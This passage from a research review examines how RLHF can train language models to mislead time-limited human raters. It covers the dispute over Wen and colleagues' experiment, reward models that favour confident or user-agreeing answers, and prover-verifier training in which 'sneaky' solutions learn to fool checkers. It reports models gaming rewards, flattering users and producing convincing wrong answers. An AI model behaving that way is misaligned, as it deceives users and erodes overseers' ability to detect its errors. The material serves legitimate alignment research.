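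The programming reward encouraged the model to write such programs. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Passing all the official tests had a lower correlation with the raters' verdicts, 0.49.

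As a control, the researchers trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy improved, and raters' miss rates rose much less, in a check on 160 of the 250 questions. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the increase.

### The dispute over the missing stories

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models received only the question, the options and the model's answer, without the story that raters could read in full. The reward models could reward an argument for sounding right, but couldn't check it against the story.

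The model in training also had too little information. The code cut each story to its first few hundred tokens, and the critics used GPT-4o to estimate that 86% to 88% of these shortened stories did not contain enough to answer the question. GPT-4o is fallible, but it picked the right option more than 90% of the time when it had the full story. A model that can't work out the answer can earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively. When the critics reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

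Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose to about 70% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

They also tried the newer model and prompts with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the original prompts must also have contributed to the pattern.

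Wen and colleagues replied that they had intended the supervision to be flawed. They argued that a reward model that can't see the story stands in for people in a hurry, who can't check every answer against a long source either. They added that popular training software commonly shortens long inputs, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive or directly rewarded deception. An appendix to their paper lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission.

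The reply is only partly convincing. Hurried raters do learn something from a text, since even the *QuALITY* workers with 45 seconds did much better than guessing. A reward model without the text is more like a rater who never opens the source. In the inequality, *d* is therefore close to zero for any error that only the source would reveal, so even a tiny bonus for style is enough. The reply also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model in training, because a developer who wants correct answers would supply the whole story.

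However, the critique does not test the most important result, because nobody rated the repaired model's answers. A more accurate model can still write more convincing wrong answers. Suppose the repaired model is wrong 30 times in 100 instead of 50, while the miss rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment. Raters would then approve about 21 wrong answers instead of 23. Users would be better off overall, but raters would be less able to find the remaining errors.

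The programming result is less vulnerable to these objections. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The experiment had only ten raters, nine of whom made more mistakes after RLHF, and the increase was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

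Both sides accept that RLHF can reward a model for misleading people, but they disagree about how often this happens in realistic training. The 24-point increase is a poor estimate of that frequency because it came from models that couldn't see the relevant text. The programming experiment is better evidence that a model can learn to pass the checks hurried people make, since its reward closely copied those checks.

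### Paid ratings and users' votes

Paid raters with a time limit judged the finished models, but none of the three training rewards came from such raters. The experiment therefore shows that the raters missed more errors after RLHF, but not that their missed errors caused the change.

Unlike paid raters, Chatbot Arena visitors and people who press the thumbs-up button in a chatbot ask their own questions, have no guideline to follow, and can rate answers as quickly as they like without losing pay. Some of them know the subject well, and a programmer may find out within minutes that the code doesn't run. But they have no duty to check anything and may approve of an answer because it agrees with them.

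Chandna and colleagues say that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in products, but they don't treat this as evidence about training on paid raters' judgments. A developer can't control how long users take before they click a feedback button, so better timers and audits would do nothing about errors that enter training through user feedback.

### Reward models that favour confidence

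Reward models can also prefer confident answers, whatever the source of their training data. Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and added a line such as "Confidence: 9". They assigned high (7 to 10) and low (0 to 3) confidence scores without regard to whether the answer was right. When two versions of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When a bad answer had a high confidence score and a good one had a low score, the reward models chose the bad answer much more often than they did without the scores.

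Language models also seem to become more confident in training. Leng and colleagues compared two models with later versions of the same models that had been through RLHF or a related method that trains directly on comparisons. When asked how sure they were of their answers to common-sense questions, the original models gave a wide range of scores, while the trained versions mostly gave scores near the top of the scale. This fits with Hosking and colleagues' observation that Llama 2 sounded assertive for its quality.

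The reward models may not have learned to prefer high confidence scores directly from raters, because datasets of human comparisons rarely include numerical confidence scores. They may have extended a preference for an assured tone to numbers, or inherited the preference for high scores from the language models they were built on.

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first gives the reward model extra training on good and bad answers with high and low confidence attached, so that it learns to score high confidence above low for good answers and below it for bad ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during RLHF:

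adjusted reward = *r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5).

Here *r* is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, *m* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At a stated confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores a point below loses 0.8.

Both remedies improved calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and kept accuracy about the same or improved it. Compared with ordinary RLHF, the first remedy reduced a Llama 3 model's average mismatch on grade-school maths by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Neither remedy needs new gold labels, which makes them cheap but limits what they can fix. If raters regularly miss a certain kind of error, the reward model may score answers that contain it above average, and the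 formula will then reward the language model for expressing high confidence in them.

The bias against hedging has persisted in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led a major ranking at the time. They compared plain answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Significantly more often than not, all five scored a plainly stated wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer, though the hedged one should score higher because it at least warns the reader. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

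Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining. They averaged each reward model's internal activity separately for hedged and plain answers, took the difference between the averages, and removed the component along that difference before the model computed its score. The corrected models tended to score plain answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked wrongly. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

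The same approach did not work for agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured agreeing on 24% to 63% of questions, even though they could pick the right answer when the user suggested nothing. Removing the component for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right.

Correcting for length can also go too far or introduce another bias. Fein and colleagues report that several newer reward models, which developers had trained on data selected to reduce the preference for length, penalised long correct answers and sometimes scored short wrong answers higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies agreement with the user and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be linked to a correction for length. A developer who removes the reward for padding, as some leaderboards do with a regression, should therefore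 check whether the model has started to sound more confident.

Replacing overall preferences with rubrics may not solve this problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an analysis in which criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight in rubrics. Longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more of these criteria, but did no better on criteria that reward leaving something out. An invented detail may satisfy a criterion that rewards detail, unless the rubric also has a criterion for accuracy.

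None of these tests traces a bias to raters who ran out of time. Fein and colleagues examined finished reward models rather than the people or models that produced the training data. But Zhou and colleagues found that raters chose hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones, so human ratings could be one source of the bias. The tests do show that a developer can't count on the reward model to filter out a preference for confident answers.

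### Training for answers that people can check

If a program can check final answers, a developer can avoid unreliable ratings by rewarding only correct answers. But this can make errors harder for people to find, because the reward doesn't encourage the model to explain itself clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school maths problems. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate on the later solutions than on the early ones. The effect was strongest on problems that the model often got wrong.

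This seems to conflict with the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on correctness misled people far less than models trained on flawed rewards. The difference may come from the tasks, the length of training, or the time limits (45 seconds and 3 to 10 minutes). Raters may also be left unsure by a solution they can't understand, whereas a persuasive one leads them to approve it.

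Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep the solutions readable by adding a much smaller model as a checker. In each round, they trained the checker to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then rewarded the large model for solutions that the checker rated highly, provided the solutions were correct when the model played a "helpful" role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. They added the sneaky solutions to the checker's training data for the next round, so the checker had to learn to spot actual mistakes.

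Over several rounds, people became better and faster at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the solutions from before training, and considerably more of them were correct. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although that result comes from a pilot with design flaws.

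A checker with about a thousandth of the large model's computing power worked well, but training became unstable when the checker was ten times weaker than that. A checker as large as the model it checked led to accurate solutions that people found hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues did not tune every version thoroughly, so these limits may shift with better settings.

They also tested a version closer to ordinary RLHF, in which the large model earned reward only for convincing the checker, whether or not its solution was correct. In each round, they trained the model until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, unless the checker proved too hard to fool. The checker generally became harder to fool each round because they retrained it on the failures with known answers. People's ability to judge the solutions did not change significantly, but this result also came from a flawed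 pilot.

The method would be most useful for tasks where raters struggle, such as evaluating legal advice or long reports. But training the checker requires known correct answers, and for those tasks a developer often has only the judgments of raters who may have missed the errors.
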